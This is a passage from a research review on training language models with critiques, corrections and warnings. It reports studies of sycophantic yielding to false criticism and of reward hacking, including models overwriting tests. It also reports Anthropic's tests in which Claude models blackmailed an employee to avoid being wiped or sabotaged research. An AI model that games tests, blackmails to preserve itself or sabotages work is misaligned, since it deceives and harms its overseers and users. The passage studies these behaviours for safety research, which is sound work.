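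The table, from the 2024 version of the paper, compares copies of a seven-billion-parameter InternLM2 model trained on critiques from different sources. The last column shows how often other models correctly revised mathematics and programming answers when they followed the trained critic's advice.

| Source of the training critiques | Correlation with human ratings of answers (×100) | Critique quality, out of 10 | Successful revisions |
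|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCritique | 59.7 | 5.17 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4 | 58.5 | 5.07 | 18.4% |
| Claude Instant | 56.8 | 5.01 | 19.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 57.3 | 4.89 | 17.7% |
| InternLM2-20B | 54.7 | 4.84 | 17.5% |

MultiCritique did better than any single source, but it only narrowly beat GPT-4 alone. Its lead over existing datasets of GPT-4 critiques was larger, with an F1 score of 75.2 on CriticBench against 67.8 for the best of them, but those datasets also contain different questions and answers. Neither comparison can show how much damage false critiques do, because merging four lists of flaws both removes false ones and adds real ones that a single model missed.

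The reinforcement learning stage gives more direct evidence. It uses pairs of better and worse critiques, which GPT-4 sometimes puts in the wrong order. Lan and colleagues therefore had four other models revise each answer eight times with each critique, and kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average. Training on the filtered pairs raised the critic's quality score from 5.71 to 6.07, while training on the unfiltered pairs lowered it to 4.84. The correlation with human ratings was almost the same either way, so the errors mainly affected the written critiques. However, GPT-4 both graded those critiques and helped produce the training data.

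### Yielding to mistaken criticism

After training, a model can also receive false criticism from a user or a reviewer. In a dataset of mistake-correction pairs, every criticized answer is wrong, so changing the answer is always the right response. A model may learn from this to change its answer whenever it is criticized.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related effect in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, using evidence in place of critiques. After a model answered a question, it received one of two messages. One suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", with no evidence. The other supplied a reference note that supported the right answer. They counted how often the first message made the model give up a right answer and how often the second led it to correct a wrong one. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers on average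 across four datasets.

They then trained the model with DPO on examples of accepting evidence, examples of resisting unsupported pressure, or both. The table shows the changes in percentage points on held-out questions. "Given up" means right answers abandoned under pressure, and "corrected" means wrong answers fixed after a reference note.

| Dataset | Accept evidence: given up | Accept evidence: corrected | Resist pressure: given up | Resist pressure: corrected | Both: given up | Both: corrected |
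|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +20.7 | +7.8 | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −26.4 | +11.5 | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | +4.2 | −12.5 | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (algebra) | +11.7 | +15.0 | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model to accept evidence made it yield more to unsupported pressure on three of the four datasets, but much less on the fourth, PopQA. This harm is therefore a risk to test for. Results also varied between models. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% of its right answers under pressure. It yielded more on all four datasets even after training to resist pressure, so some of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the content of the examples.

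Training on both kinds of example worked best for Llama-3.1-8B, though the model still yielded more on algebra. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both behaviors, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

An earlier experiment shows a larger benefit from balancing examples of accepting and resisting persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models argue about trivia questions and trained on the replies that led to more right answers. When training only rewarded accepting the other model's answer, Llama-3.1-70B adopted false claims 85.8% of the time, up from 60.8%. When training only rewarded resistance, it accepted just 13.7% of valid corrections, down from 61.5%. With equal numbers of both kinds of example, it adopted 22.7% of the false claims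 and accepted 68.7% of the valid corrections.

The balanced training seems to have taught the model to compare its own answer with the proposed one. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers predicted almost perfectly whether it would switch. This comparison is sensible, but it fails when the model gives the false answer a higher probability.

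### Rewarding the right kind of change

Reinforcement learning can make the same distinction through its reward. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer scientific questions, then answer again after receiving a comment. The comment opposed the first answer, supported it or neutrally asked the model to check it, regardless of whether the answer was right. It contained no scientific information, and its tone didn't indicate whether the answer should change.

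The reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong, and −1 for giving up a right answer. SCoRe's bonus for progress has a similar purpose, but in SCoRe the model revises after a fixed instruction.

The table shows averages over three benchmarks for Qwen3.5-9B, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|
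| None | 2.78 | 2.68 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| Separate rewards for the four outcomes | 7.54 | 3.33 |
| Tuned rewards, with more weight on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 |
| The same, with another model settling the final answer | 13.54 | 4.58 |

Rewarding only the final answer increased useful and harmful changes by about the same amount. Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect, and in its strongest version harmful changes outnumbered useful ones. The full system had the highest accuracy after criticism, 55.6%, but it lost about a tenth of its initially correct answers. Without the extra model, it lost less than 4% of them. A developer who cares most about keeping correct answers might therefore prefer the version without the extra model, despite its lower overall accuracy.

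Training on critiques can also make a model better at judging when to change an answer. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) started with a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model that often changed right answers to wrong ones. Fine-tuning the model on its own critiques, followed by reinforcement learning, made it do this less often.

Conversely, a model can become more likely to give in when told it is wrong, even if its training includes no critiques. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a model to predict the products of chemical reactions, first on another model's solutions and then on its own. After the first stage, telling the model its answer was wrong lowered accuracy by 3.7 points compared with neutrally asking it to review the answer. After the last stage, which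 used DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions, it lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. Part of the increase came from the model having more right answers to lose, but the loss also grew as a share of accuracy, from 13% to 22%.

The wording of criticism also matters. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 each gave up about 30% of their right answers when told only that the answer was incorrect. They gave up none when they received a critique of their reasoning without that verdict. The critic didn't know the right answer. The samples were small, but the results suggest that a critic that may be wrong should describe the problem it sees without declaring the answer incorrect.

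### When a true comment changes the wrong answers

Training a model to keep its right answers under pressure can also make it keep wrong ones when a user corrects it. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models after fine-tuning them not to give in to users. When a model had answered a question wrongly and the user tentatively suggested the right answer, the model accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time.

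Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied how models apply comments about style and format too widely. One comment asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. The model should follow it when asked to "Write a basic Queue class in Python", but should still answer in words when asked whether Python or Julia is more popular, or when asked about the Haitian revolution.

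Their method is called Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO). It turns one comment into a training set in four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of request to which the comment might apply.
2. In each category, GPT-4 writes some requests where the comment applies and others that look related but where it doesn't. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset.
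3. The model answers all of these requests without seeing the comment. Where the comment applies, the model also revises its answer to follow it.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers where the comment applies and to reproduce its original answers everywhere else.

The loss combines both aims:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{applies}}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{unrelated}}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{related}})$$

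The first term compares each revised answer with the original. The other two are ordinary supervised losses on the model's own earlier answers, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly these losses keep the model's behavior from changing.

Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B with 100 comments, training separately for each one. A score of 1 in the middle column means the model followed the comment much better than before. The last column measures any change, in either direction, on requests where the comment doesn't apply, so lower is better.

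| Method | Change where the comment applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning on revised and unchanged answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The abstract reports a 30% reduction in overgeneralization, but the averages in the table imply a 70% reduction, from 0.50 with the comment in the prompt to 0.15 with C3PO. With C3PO, though, the model followed the comment somewhat less well where it did apply. All the prompting tests told the model to use the comment only where relevant, but this was not enough to prevent overgeneralization.

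GPT-4 decided which training and test requests each comment applied to. The scores therefore measure how well the model learned GPT-4's view of where a comment applies, which may differ from what the user meant. For example, a user who asks for code without explanations may still want a warning about a dangerous command.

A developer may also want a model to follow several comments at once. The researchers trained a separate LoRA add-on for each comment, then added two together for each of ten pairs of comments. The combined models followed both comments about as well as the separate models had.

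Some later work limits feedback to particular parts of an answer. Kara and Ersoy used step-by-step comments, and *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* used critiques that quote the faulty passage. In the second paper, a small model's critiques of its own work also concentrated the change on the error, though less strongly than a larger model's critiques did, and training on them kept most of the larger model's advantage over GRPO. These methods help the model identify what was wrong in one answer, but they don't determine which future requests the lesson should affect. Ma and colleagues' joint training is closer to C3PO because it teaches the model when to change an answer and when to keep it. Its mixed results suggest that such boundaries are harder to teach than rules of style.

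### Tests for the feedback and the trained model

A trainer can check a correction by its outcome, as Lan and colleagues did. Several models revise the answer with and without the critique, and the trainer keeps the critique only if it leads to better revisions. In *Critique-RL*, GPT-4o reviewed 600 critiques that had helped turn a wrong answer into a right one. It found that 96.2% had judged the answer correctly and rated 93.3% as high quality. The rest had worked despite their faults, like the LeMa correction that reached the right number of photos with a false explanation. Reading a random sample is therefore also worthwhile, but 50 critiques give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If ten of them contain errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%.

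The training data should also include critiques of correct outputs. In *Double-Checker* (2025), examples with a wrong answer include a critique followed by a new solution, while those with a right answer include a critique that confirms it and no real revision. The trained model then needs to be tested on both mistaken criticism of right answers and valid criticism of wrong ones, with the results counted separately. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. If criticism makes it give up 10% of its right answers and fix 30% of its wrong ones, it loses 80 correct answers and gains 60. A combined count of 140 changed answers would not show that accuracy fell from 80% to 78%.

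Some answers would change on a second try without any criticism, so Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, repeated each conversation with the critical message deleted. Across eleven models, the ones that yielded most to a message asserting the opposite answer were often not the ones that yielded most to a general challenge, so a test should include both. Results from a small trial model may also not hold for a larger one. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the smallest Qwen model gave up 17.9% of its right answers under pushback and fixed only 3.6% of its wrong ones, while the two rates were about equal in models with seven or eight billion parameters.

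The trainer can check whether a lesson has spread too far by testing the model, before and after training, on requests where the feedback shouldn't apply. The most useful requests resemble the original case. For the comment about the film's cost, these would include problems that ask for revenue instead of profit and problems in which the seller has no fixed costs. Comparing two sets of answers from the model before training shows how much the answers vary by chance.

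## When does describing a mistake teach the mistake?

A model trained on a text that contains an error may still learn the error, even when a correct comment is clearly attached to the text. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Negation Neglect* with six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated thousands of supporting documents, such as Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility.

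They then added several sentences before and after each document, warning that its contents were false and that nobody should believe them. For each claim, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, and asked it 50 questions. The table shows how often the answers treated the claim as true.

| Training documents | Claim treated as true |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Supporting the claim, no warnings | 92.4% |
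| Supporting the claim, with warnings | 88.6% |
| Supporting the claim, with the true version of events added | 39.9% |
| Denying the claim within the sentence (two claims tested) | 0% and 7% |

The warnings lowered the rate by less than four points. Repeating them before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The model could interpret the warnings, because when the same documents were in its prompt, it treated the claims as true in only 15.3% of its answers. GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model showed the same effect. With the smaller Qwen model, Mayne and colleagues also tried other labels, such as marking a claim as fiction or giving it a 3% chance of being true, but the rate still rose from 12.0% to more than 97%.

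Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same with Qwen3-8B, measuring how often the model's answers treated the claim as false. After training on the Sheeran documents, 22% of answers did, whether or not the documents included warnings. For documents about an invented dentist, the figure was 30% without warnings and 0% with them. For new documents that Penman wrote about 24 invented novelists, it was 1% either way.

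Retracted scientific papers may be a natural case of the same effect. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found models that repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. The evidence is weak because these models may also have been trained on copies without the retraction notice.

### Why can a model ignore the warning?

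A model can learn the documents without accepting the claim. Mayne and colleagues showed this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained a model on the documents and on 150 open-ended questions answered by the original model, which had not been trained on the claim. The model kept denying the eruption in conversation, while its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the questions. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model soon began to affirm the claim. Something about training other than the loss therefore favors accepting the claim. Mayne and colleagues call it an inductive bias and do not explain its origin.

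Part of the reason may be that every document about a claim carried the same kind of warning. In hindsight relabeling, good and bad outputs follow different labels, so a model that ignores the label predicts the outputs less well. When every document has a warning, a model can ignore it and predict the claim just as well. Even in hindsight relabeling, the labels may serve only to separate two kinds of text, since Wang and colleagues found that random strings worked as well as "correct" and "incorrect" in training on failed solutions.

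This can't be the whole explanation. Mayne and colleagues tried, on a small scale, to teach a model what the warnings meant. They trained it on many claims that appeared both in documents with warnings and in documents that plainly described the claims as false. The results were mixed or negative.

### Adding the truth, or denying the claim outright

Adding what really happened, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, more than halved how often models accepted the claims, though it worked least well for the more plausible ones. Wording the documents so that each sentence negated the claim ("Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold") worked much better.

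The repeated warnings failed even though they were in the sentences on either side of the claim, so placing a denial close to the error is not enough. With "did not win", the model never learns to write the assertion, but the denied words can still affect its output. The 7% in the table comes from the invented dentist, Brennan Holloway. After training on documents stating that he was not a dentist, the model denied that he was one in open-ended answers, but still filled in "dentist" when asked to complete a sentence about him. Masking the loss on words related to dentistry lowered the rate to 1.6%.

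Correcting the text itself also worked in a test with real misinformation. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions, which replaced the false statement rather than only warning about it, and 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. The test was small, with three training runs per condition, and the number of answers asserting arson arrests after training on the false posts ranged from two to eight out of 12 per run.

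A model's answers to direct questions may not show how much false training statements affect its decisions. In the same study, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", a thousand for each country. The models then preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests. In a game, the models answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed program used their answers to choose a capital. This training raised the share of games in which the program chose the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues asked several kinds of question to rule out mere repetition, but the 88.6% may still overstate how far a claim would affect a model's decisions.

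### Misbehavior under a warning

The more important question for training on described mistakes is whether warnings fail for behavior as they do for facts. Mayne and colleagues generated conversations in which an assistant misbehaved and put a warning at the top, such as "The model should not produce responses like this." They trained models on these as plain documents, without the formatting that marks chat turns, and then tested the models in conversation.

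Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on conversations with warnings, became misaligned about as often as a copy trained on the same conversations without them. The effect was strongest on questions similar to the training conversations, and it didn't appear in every model. The forum post *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* describes the result more mildly, placing the misalignment between the levels seen in models trained without the warning and models trained on good behavior. In a comment, Ivanov estimates that the warning prevented roughly 20% to 80% of the effect, depending on the case.

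These descriptions are compatible if the warning did little to reduce the behavior the model had practiced but did more to stop it from spreading to other situations. That would also explain why warnings look weaker for facts, where most questions concern the claim the documents repeat. Nobody has tested this directly. Either way, a warning doesn't reliably make examples of bad behavior safe to imitate.

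### Why does stating the error in advance help?

In a short experiment that isn't in the paper, Mayne and colleagues turned each document into an assistant's reply and preceded it with a user message containing a paragraph that described the claim. They masked the loss on that paragraph but not on the document. The model didn't take up the claim at all, even though it was learning to write whole documents that asserted it.

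A likely explanation is that the paragraph made the claim easy to predict. Suppose a document continues "The gold medal went to" and the model gives "Ed Sheeran" a probability of 0.01. If we treat the name as a single token, training pushes up the model's internal score for it in proportion to 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the user's message has already stated the claim, the model can copy the name and might give it a probability of 0.95. The push is then proportional to only 0.05, so training does little to store the claim in the weights. Masking prevents the model from learning the claim from the paragraph. In the main experiment, by contrast, the warnings were part of the text the model learned to write, and a warning that "the described achievement" never happened doesn't help the model predict what the achievement was.

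*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to behavior. If the training answers contain programs that cheat on their tests, the researchers add an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the prompt. The trained model then cheats less when the instruction is absent. The instruction requests the cheating rather than warning against it, but the same explanation fits, because the request makes the cheating easy to predict.

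The protection is incomplete. Ivanov cites a reinforcement learning experiment in which such a prompt reduced cheating from 79% to 37%, still far above the 0.2% measured before training. The post on inoculation prompting suggests also training on examples with neither the instruction nor the bad behavior, so that the model learns to connect the two. Its author knew of no test of this idea.

### Documents about reward hacking

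A description can affect behavior even without an example to imitate. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by overwriting a test so that a faulty program passes it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study published by Anthropic, used two sets of documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The "pro" documents described a Claude that reward hacks whenever it can, and the "anti" documents described one that never does and follows the user's intent. Neither set contained demonstrations, and both used words related to reward hacking about equally often.

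The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with reported faults. The table shows results for the two most capable models, as percentages of responses. "Reward-seeking reasoning" means the model reasoned about maximizing its reward before answering.

| Model and measure | Before | After "pro" documents | After "anti" documents |
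|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

Both sets discussed reward hacking at length but had opposite effects on it, so what the documents claimed about Claude mattered more than how often they mentioned the behavior. The "anti" documents denied the behavior outright, so their success is consistent with the results for "did not win". But they also made the XL model reason about reward more often. Hu and colleagues suspect this was because some of the documents presented reward as a goal, arguing that following the user's intent was the best way to maximize it. Results for the smaller models were less consistent. The "pro" documents didn't increase reward hacking in one of them, and the "anti" documents didn't reduce it in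 the smallest, which often failed to stay on task.

The researchers then trained the Haiku models further. After a minimal round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of the answers, the "pro" model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the baseline and 0.01% for the "anti" model. More realistic training reduced this behavior to zero or nearly zero. All but one of the more realistic training schemes also removed the increase in deception. Slight increases in reward hacking remained after "pro" training, though some may be due to chance. The benefit of the "anti" documents persisted after reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, but not after supervised fine-tuning.

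Further training may hide an effect without removing it. In another experiment, models showed almost no reward-seeking reasoning after supervised fine-tuning. They then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat more, but those that had first been trained on the "pro" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

The "anti" set contained 92 million tokens and the "pro" set 150 million, all used at the end of pretraining. The same statements scattered through ordinary text would probably have had less effect. The study didn't test critiques, since none of the "anti" documents showed an instance of reward hacking and explained what was wrong with it.

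### Why did retry data work?

Models trained on retry data made fewer errors, even though up to half of the steps in that data were wrong. No study has directly compared retry data with documents like Mayne and colleagues', so any explanation of the difference is inferred from experiments that differ in several ways.

| Training text | Does the loss cover the error? | Is it the same error each time? | What corrects it? | Is the format the same in use? | Result |
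|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry data | Yes, unless masked | No, errors are random | A retraction and the right step, at once | Yes | More right answers |
| Documents with warnings | Yes | Yes | Only a warning | No | Claim accepted in 88.6% of answers |
| Documents with the true version added | Yes | Yes | The true version | No | 39.9% |
| Documents that deny the claim | The text never asserts it | Yes | A denial in the same sentence | No | 0% and 7% |
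| Bad conversations with warnings | Yes | No, but the same kinds recur | Only a warning | No | In one model, about as misaligned as without warnings |

The number of different errors matters because a model usually produces one of the more probable continuations. In retry data, many different errors share the probability of a wrong step, so each is less likely than a right step. If a single error instead fills half of the cases and two right steps split the other half equally, the error has a probability of 0.5 and each right step 0.25. A model that always produces the most likely continuation will then make the error every time. With two equally likely right steps, this happens whenever the error's share is above one-third. The Sheeran documents are close to the extreme case, since nearly all name the same false winner.

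In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the effects of random and consistent errors. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions, without labels or corrections. The errors were either random or followed a single false rule for each type of problem. When the largest model (86 million parameters) wrote its most likely solution to new problems, it was right 52.8% of the time after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones.

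Some of that gap arises because random errors divide their probability among many wrong answers. To account for this, Krestnikov added up the probability of every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the right answer 50% of the combined probability of right and wrong answers. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0%, somewhat above that baseline, after training on random errors, but only 48.8% after training on errors that followed a consistent rule. When the false rule accounted for 60% of the training solutions, models gave its answer a higher probability than the right one in 72% of comparisons. At 80% of the solutions, they did so in 90% of comparisons.

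The number of different errors may matter less than whether the model can predict which one comes next. In larger models, with up to three billion parameters, Krestnikov let a single digit in the problem determine which of about ten errors appeared. The right answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%, although this may partly reflect lower confidence in the right answers. One of the consistent rules, which corrupted only the first multiplication, was an exception. It left the right answer with a 55.6% share, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

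### How strong is the evidence for each difference?

Masking has had mixed results in several settings. It made almost no difference on average to the accuracy of Ye and colleagues' models, though it reduced how often they needed to retry at the highest error rate. It helped more with coding agents. *SWE-Lego* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mostly successful attempts to fix software, which often included failed commands. Masking those steps raised the share of problems solved from 40.2% to 42.2% for the eight-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Failed commands tend to take the same few forms, such as a badly formatted argument, so they may be easier to learn than random errors, but the paper didn't test that explanation.

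In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on mistakes followed by a teacher's reflection and a corrected action. Masking the mistakes helped overall, but the unmasked model did better on one test set. Masking therefore looks like a sensible precaution for agents, though it added only two to three points in *SWE-Lego*.

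The evidence on corrections comes mainly from Mayne and colleagues. They found that stating what actually happened helped, while a warning alone hardly did. This fits retry data, where the right step always follows the mistake. But they didn't vary the distance between the error and the correction while keeping the wording the same. The comparison with "did not win" changes the distance and removes the assertion, so it can't show which change matters.

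Matching the training format to the model's later use clearly helps, at least when the training includes the right response in that format. Penman trained Qwen3-8B on the Sheeran and dentist documents without warnings and, at the same time, on answers to questions about them. The answers came from a copy of the model that had been told the content was fictional. The trained model then treated the claims as false in 95% and 100% of its answers. Mayne and colleagues' questions about Vesuvius had a similar effect, but only while they remained in the training data. Retry data already matches the format of later use. A model that makes a wrong step can go on to write the retraction, as it did in training, and still be marked correct. In a conversation about the Olympics, by contrast, the answer usually ends before any warning would appear.

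Prior knowledge of the truth gives a model little protection. The original Qwen model rejected the Sheeran claim, and Tian and Rizoiu's models presumably knew the capital of France. Prior knowledge seems to help more when the training text also contains the truth, since added corrections worked best for the least plausible claims. In an informal test, Mayne and colleagues mixed equal numbers of documents asserting and denying a claim, and models rejected the more outlandish claims almost completely. Ye and colleagues' models started with no knowledge, but they learned the right steps from text that also contained wrong ones.

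The experiments also differ in the stage and amount of training. Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch, and their models didn't learn to correct errors through LoRA fine-tuning. Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models with LoRA. They found similar results with adapters of different ranks up to 64, but didn't try training all of the weights. Ivanov points out that when Mayne and colleagues used repeated warnings, the effect was weaker after fewer training steps.

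Two experiments would test the role of repetition more directly. The first would use retry data with the same wrong step every time, followed by [BACK] and the right step. If the calculation is right, the model should make that error often but retract it. The second would keep the warnings in the Olympic documents but name a different false winner in each document. A model trained on those documents should be much less likely to consistently name any one of the false winners.

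## Do explanations of bad conduct make a model behave better?

A request for help with breaking into a neighbor's wifi has no single right reply, unlike a question about an Olympic race, but some replies are clearly worse than others. Training text can condemn a bad reply ("the assistant should not answer like this"), explain what is wrong with it (breaking into the network invades the neighbor's privacy) or show a better one. Mayne and colleagues trained models on chats headed by warnings that only condemned the conduct, and in one model the warnings hardly helped. Most other studies use text that both explains what is wrong and shows a better reply, so it is hard to tell how much the explanation contributes.

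### Rewriting harmful replies

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them to its own replies. The first stage had five steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply. For the wifi request, it recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack.
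2. A prompt based on one of the principles asks the model how its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites its reply to remove the harm. The new reply advises against the hacking and gives the same two reasons.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with randomly chosen principles until there are four revisions.
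5. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on the requests and the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

The training text leaves out the harmful reply and the critique, just as ILF leaves out the first summary and the comment, so this stage trains the model on the better reply. But some of the explanation remains, because the revision repeats the reasons from the critique. Bai and colleagues wanted the revision to include these reasons because their earlier assistant had often avoided sensitive questions with stock phrases.

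Human raters found the resulting model less harmful than the purely helpful one, but more harmful than a model trained by RLHF on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. In a second stage, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning on those choices produced a model less harmful than all three.

Bai and colleagues also had models revise their replies without first writing a critique, to test whether the critique was necessary. A reward model trained on human judgments of harm then scored the revisions. Critiques improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were generally less harmful than its original replies. Similarly, much of the improvement in the Reddit summaries came from simply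 asking for a better version. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. They compared only the revisions, not models trained on each kind of revision.

### Why did Claude models resort to blackmail?

In 2025, Anthropic tested models as agents in invented dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to have the model wiped and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle canceled the plan. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the short public version of a later investigation.

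In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded Claude's bad conduct, but concluded that the safety training had a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. When Claude worked as an agent, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories in its pretraining data do. Many of those stories feature dangerous AI.

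The evidence that explaining bad conduct makes a model behave better is indirect. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, perhaps because safety training had linked good conduct to the Claude character. But further safety training reduced the misconduct, which is evidence against safety training having caused it.

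### Good conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like those in the tests. They generated thousands of cases in which an AI could reach its goal unethically, and kept only the responses in which it declined to. For a second version of the data, the model responded with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed these instructions before training. The responses in both versions show good conduct, but those in the second contain much more reasoning about ethics and values.

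They then built a dataset that looked quite different from the tests. In this "difficult advice" data, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the reply explains what to do and why. Claude first drafted each reply, then rewrote it with the relevant section of its constitution in view. (Anthropic now uses this name for a long document describing Claude's values and character.)

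The table shows the average rate of misconduct in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar situations, good conduct (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar situations, good conduct with more ethical reasoning (30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
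| Difficult advice, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Difficult advice (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Showing good conduct helped a little, and adding the reasoning helped much more. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But the additional instructions used to produce the reasoning also asked for honesty, openness and deference to humans, so they may have changed more than the amount of explanation. The responses produced without those instructions also included some ethical reasoning. For example, one identified an "ethical dilemma" before declining to sabotage a competitor.

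The final rewriting had an even larger effect, reducing the figure for the advice data from 19% to about 1%. It could have improved both the advice and the reasons behind it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. It does show that models learn very little from some explanations, because the first drafts had also been written under an instruction to follow the constitution. The result is compatible with Bai and colleagues' finding on critiques, because they compared revisions with and without a critique, whereas Kutasov and colleagues compared revised replies with unrevised ones.

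Training on the advice data also gave the best overall score in a broader automated assessment. Training on situations similar to the three tests hardly improved the results, even though that dataset was much larger. In the blackmail test, a model trained on the advice considered threatening Kyle, rejected that as manipulation and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. Before training, models that chose blackmail often recognized the ethical problem too, but decided that their goal outweighed it.

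Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test, according to Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar situations, though, so its score is weaker evidence of good conduct in general. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on them too, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure that remain in agents using models from across the industry, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

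Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's results. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, a post by a group that studies similar methods, says that Kutasov and colleagues don't give enough detail for others to repeat the work.

### Teaching the principles first

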